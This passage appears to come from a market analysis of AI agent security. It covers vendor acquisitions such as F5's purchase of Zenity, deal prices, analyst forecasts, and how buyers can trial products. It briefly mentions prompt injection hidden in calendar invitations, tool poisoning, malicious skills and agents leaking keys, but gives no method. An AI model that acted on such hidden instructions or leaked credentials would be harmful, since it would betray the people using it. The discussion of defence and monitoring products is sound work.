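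Scanning alone is now too cheap to support much of a business. Scanning 500 skills with skill-vetter and Qwen3.6 would cost a company about 58 cents in model fees. Most of the expense is staff time spent on false alarms. A vendor could charge for saving that time, because it can review a popular skill once and share the result with every customer that uses it. Snyk's catalogue of MCP servers works this way. Shared reviews help least with add-ons that a company wrote itself, since no other customer has them.

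Customers may also pay to have one set of rules for several assistants. Claude Code and Codex use different settings files, so a company with both has to translate each rule and check that it works in both. A commercial product can keep doing this as the assistants change. It is also hard to get quick decisions about unusual actions for free, with someone to call when a decision is wrong.

### The acquisitions

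The table lists the main deals. Some prices are press estimates.

| Buyer | Company | Announced | What the buyer gained | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | Invariant Labs | June 2025 | A scanner for MCP servers | Not disclosed |
| Check Point | Cyata | February 2026 | Discovery and control of agents | At most about $65 million, inferred from press estimates |
| Palo Alto Networks | Koi | February 2026 | Discovery and auditing on endpoints | $300 million |
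| Cisco | Astrix | May 2026 | Control of agents' keys and accounts | About $400 million, reported |
| Fortinet | Virtue AI | August 2026 | Run-time protection and automated testing | No figure found |
| CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI and Dreadnode | November 2026 | Run-time filters and simulated attacks | $495 million for both, reported |
| F5 | Zenity | December 2026 | Discovery and run-time control of agents | About $700 million |

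Koi's price shows that press estimates can be unreliable. The Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported in January that Palo Alto Networks and Koi were discussing $400 million, and repeated that estimate in April in *Palo Alto Networks completes $400 million acquisition of Koi*. But *MoFo Advises Palo Alto Networks* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the total at $300 million, in cash and in stock awards that replace those Koi's staff already had. This figure is better evidence because the firm advised Palo Alto Networks and worked on the contract. It is still a high price for a company founded in 2024 that had raised $48 million.

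The estimate for Astrix also comes from Calcalist. Cisco did not disclose the terms, and The Information had earlier reported a range of $250 million to $350 million. Check Point bought Cyata along with Cyclops and Rotate. SecurityWeek cites a Calcalist report that the three cost about $150 million together, including $85 million for Cyclops. On those figures, Cyata cost at most about $65 million. Cyata had emerged from stealth the previous July with $8.5 million in funding, according to Calcalist.

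Globes' *Check Point buys 3 Israeli startups for over $150m* reports that Check Point will build Cyata's technology into its AI security platform. Palo Alto Networks (2026) is adding Koi's technology to two existing products, but still sells it separately to customers who use another company's endpoint software.

### Zenity and F5

Among these purchases, Zenity's has the highest price given for a single company. Two former Microsoft employees founded Zenity in 2021, before today's coding assistants existed. By August 2026 it had more than 230 employees and said it had tripled its revenue in each of the past two years. Zenity (2026) announced a $125 million funding round that month to pay for its expansion, and the company agreed to be sold four months later.

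Zenity lets administrators describe in plain language what agents must not do, and its AI assistant turns the description into rules. Zenity then checks each agent action against those rules. It covers agents in business software and on cloud platforms, as well as coding assistants such as Claude, Codex and Cursor.

Zenity says that it "deterministically" allows, changes or blocks actions by understanding an agent's intent. A fixed rule, such as a ban on deleting databases, could plausibly work that way. But software has to infer intent from incomplete evidence, and Deutscher reports that Zenity uses AI models to catch malicious activity. Those models can misjudge an action, so the claim shouldn't reassure a buyer who hasn't seen error rates for the product.

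F5 acknowledges that Zenity's product can block actions only as far as each platform's connections allow, according to *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026). F5 can block traffic anywhere its own equipment handles it, but it doesn't know what an agent is supposed to be doing. F5 wants to combine the two so that, for example, an agent could still read a calendar invitation while F5's system blocked an instruction hidden in it.

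In the earlier example of the stolen cloud key, F5's system might detect the key on its way to the ticket service, and Zenity's records might show that the agent had no reason to send it. The combination would work less well for a secret that a local MCP server reads on the laptop, because there is no network traffic until the data leaves. Zenity's endpoint software would have to detect the read by itself. The two companies still have to build the combined product.

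F5 puts the price at about $700 million, plus stock to retain Zenity's staff. Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026) reports $750 million in cash and $150 million in stock. The stock for staff probably explains most of the difference. F5's figure also excludes any cash Zenity holds, which a buyer usually pays extra for, and Zenity had recently raised a lot of cash. Investors valued the company at $500 million in August, so even the lower price is about 40% higher.

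F5 expects its purchase of Zenity to close between January and March 2027, if regulators approve it, and to add about $20 million to its revenue in the fiscal year that ends in September 2027. That revenue covers only the six to nine months after closing. At an even rate, it would be about $27 million to $40 million a year, and the price would be 18 to 26 times that. This calculation is rough, especially for a company that is growing quickly, but it suggests that F5 is paying mainly for future sales. F5 also expects the deal to reduce its profit margin by about one percentage point in the same fiscal year.

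### Will inventories become a feature?

In October, Jonathan Care, a KuppingerCole analyst formerly at Gartner, made the clearest forecast for this market in *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026). He compared agent security with the early market for fraud detection, where vendors sold separate tools for recognising devices, applying rules and analysing behaviour. He said these became a real market once buyers wanted a system that combined all the signals and made a decision on each payment in real time.

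Care expects the lasting product in agent security to do the same for agents' actions, taking into account who the agent is working for. Several other functions would become features of larger platforms, including inventories of AI components and most posture management, which checks systems for weak settings and excessive permissions. Care also expects gateways and model providers to absorb products that only detect prompt injection.

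There is a good argument for this forecast. An inventory is most complete when it combines several sources, and the large platforms already have many of them. A list of agents also creates work for the customer without stopping anything. S&P Global similarly calls discovery only a starting point, because customers soon want to act on what they find. It bases this on earlier markets for cloud security tools, which also began with discovery.

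The deals support the claim about inventories. Check Point is adding Cyata's map of agents to its platform, F5 is adding SurePath's discovery features to its own, and Invariant Labs' scanner is now part of Snyk's range. Microsoft has added its own inventory to Defender.

The acquisition prices give less support to the idea that buyers value run-time decisions most. Zenity and Fiddler, which both block harmful behaviour, were among the most expensive companies. F5 is paying $700 million for Zenity, and the Wall Street Journal's report implies a price of roughly $400 million for Fiddler. But Astrix, which deals mainly with access keys, reportedly cost about as much as Fiddler, and Koi, which is best known for auditing add-ons, cost $300 million. Zenity also does discovery and posture management, and nobody outside the deal knows how much of its price is for each function.

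The comparison with fraud also has a weakness, because a run-time product for agents has to monitor more places and gets less feedback on its decisions. A bank makes one main decision about a payment, at a point every payment has to pass, and often learns later from the customer whether it was right. Toyoda and colleagues counted 15 routes by which an agent's actions can take effect, and no single control covers them all. If an agent sends a file it shouldn't have, nobody may ever report it.

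Care's forecast is about which functions people will continue to buy as products, and a product can outlast the independence of the company that made it. Run-time control looks likely to remain something customers pay for, but the deals suggest that they will often buy it from a large company. In August, Fortinet agreed to buy Virtue AI partly for its run-time protection. *Fortinet’s Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation* (Kerravala, 2026) argues that companies need to retest an agent whenever its model, data, tools or permissions change. That is another continuous service, and a large platform can sell it as easily as a startup can.

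### The case for an independent specialist

A specialist can offer the same protection for every assistant, which matters because many developers use more than one, according to Snyk's data. Anthropic has little reason to build controls for Codex, or OpenAI for Claude Code. Microsoft covers other companies' agents, but it also sells Copilot, so a customer might reasonably wonder whether it gives its rivals' products equal attention.

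Specialists have also done much of the best research. Invariant Labs drew attention to tool poisoning, and AIR Security found Plugin4Shell. Koi exposed GlassWorm, postmark-mcp and ClawHavoc before Palo Alto Networks acquired it. A small company that studies only agents may well notice a new attack sooner than a large one with dozens of products to maintain.

A product doesn't have to come from an independent startup to have the first advantage. Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and F5 don't sell popular coding assistants, so they have as much reason as a startup to support all of them. Buying Koi didn't give Palo Alto Networks a motive to favour Cursor over Claude Code.

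A sale can still make a product less neutral between security companies. The analyst firm Futurum, cited by KBY Technologies, reports that Zenity has ties to Copilot Studio and supplies information for Microsoft's agent risk scores. F5 competes with Microsoft in security, so either company might let the connection lapse. GovInfoSecurity reports that F5 will keep offering Zenity separately, but KBY Technologies could not find that promise in F5's press release. A customer who depends on the Microsoft connection has reason to ask for a contract that guarantees it.

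Specialists have a research advantage, but it is hard to keep. Once a specialist publishes an attack, competitors can write a detection rule the same day. A large company can also buy the researchers, and F5 is gaining more than 30 by acquiring Zenity. Palo Alto Networks already had its own team, Unit 42, which found the malicious skills that got past ClawHub in May. There is little evidence so far on whether the specialists' research will slow under their new owners.

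These deals are also a biased sample, because they leave out the specialists that stayed independent or failed. New specialists are still appearing. Care cites a count of 62 early funding rounds for cybersecurity companies in the third quarter of 2026, worth $1.16 billion in total. Most likely, specialists will keep appearing and larger companies will buy many of them within a few years. A one-year contract and an inventory that can be exported would be sensible precautions for a customer.

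### How buyers compare products

Analyst firms such as Gartner help buyers decide which products to compare. Gartner uses the term "guardian agents" for AI systems that supervise other agents and can step in when one does something it shouldn't. Its broader category, "AI security platforms", covers products that monitor and protect a company's AI systems. A scanner for skills might fit neither category well, although it could be what a company with many developers needs.

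In April, Gartner called Zenity the "company to beat" in another category, AI agent governance. Zenity quotes Gartner as citing the product's design, its intent-based detection and continued interest from users, but no measured detection rate. Zenity's press release includes Gartner's disclaimer that it publishes opinions and does not endorse any vendor. The RSAC contest also reflects opinion, since Forrester preferred Realm Labs to the winner, Geordie AI.

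Buyers can also look for gaps in a product by checking it against the free Top 10 list of risks for agents from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. The list includes hijacked goals, misused tools and compromised add-ons. For compromised add-ons, a buyer could ask whether the product detects a changed tool description on a remote server, how long that takes and for which assistants. The list is less useful for scoring products, because a vendor can say it "covers" a risk after adding one weak rule. Zenity's researchers also co-lead the list, so the company helps write a checklist that its customers may use to judge its products.

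Figures about the size of the problem often come from sellers too. F5's announcement cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 47% of organisations reported a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. That figure depends heavily on what counts as an incident, which could range from a blocked prompt injection to a stolen database. In January, Palo Alto Networks' *What's shaping the AI agent security market in 2026* (2026) announced the end of the experimental phase for agents, but in Forrester's survey from the previous quarter, 50% of organisations were still testing agents and only 24% had them in production.

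Market forecasts need the same caution. Gartner predicts that more than half of large companies will use AI security platforms by 2028, according to *2026 Security Emerging*, which tracks such predictions and lists this one as too early to judge. Gartner sells research to vendors as well as buyers, so it benefits when a new category attracts attention. In *Securing the agentic enterprise*, McKinsey expects the $220 billion cybersecurity market to grow by about 13% a year, mainly because companies will rebuild existing products for AI. This matches Care's view, but McKinsey wrote the article for security companies looking for opportunities, and the figure covers all of cybersecurity.

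Forecasts for protecting AI are also hard to compare. Software Strategies Blog found that Gartner and the research firm MarketsandMarkets give matching figures for 2026 but count different things. For example, MarketsandMarkets includes services and governance software. The match is therefore not evidence that either figure is right.

No laboratory has tested whole products, so a buyer's best evidence is a trial on its own machines. Suppose 20 developers use a product for ten working days, and their agents take 120 actions per person per day, half the number of events in Elastic's logs. If the product wrongly stopped 0.1% of those 24,000 actions, it would cause about 24 interruptions, enough for a fair estimate of how annoying it would be.

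The same trial would give the buyer much less information about detection. If the buyer staged ten attacks and the product stopped nine, its true detection rate on similar attacks could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Running two products on the same attacks would help, because the buyer could examine each attack that only one stopped. The buyer should choose the attacks, since a vendor's demonstration will probably include only those its product can stop.
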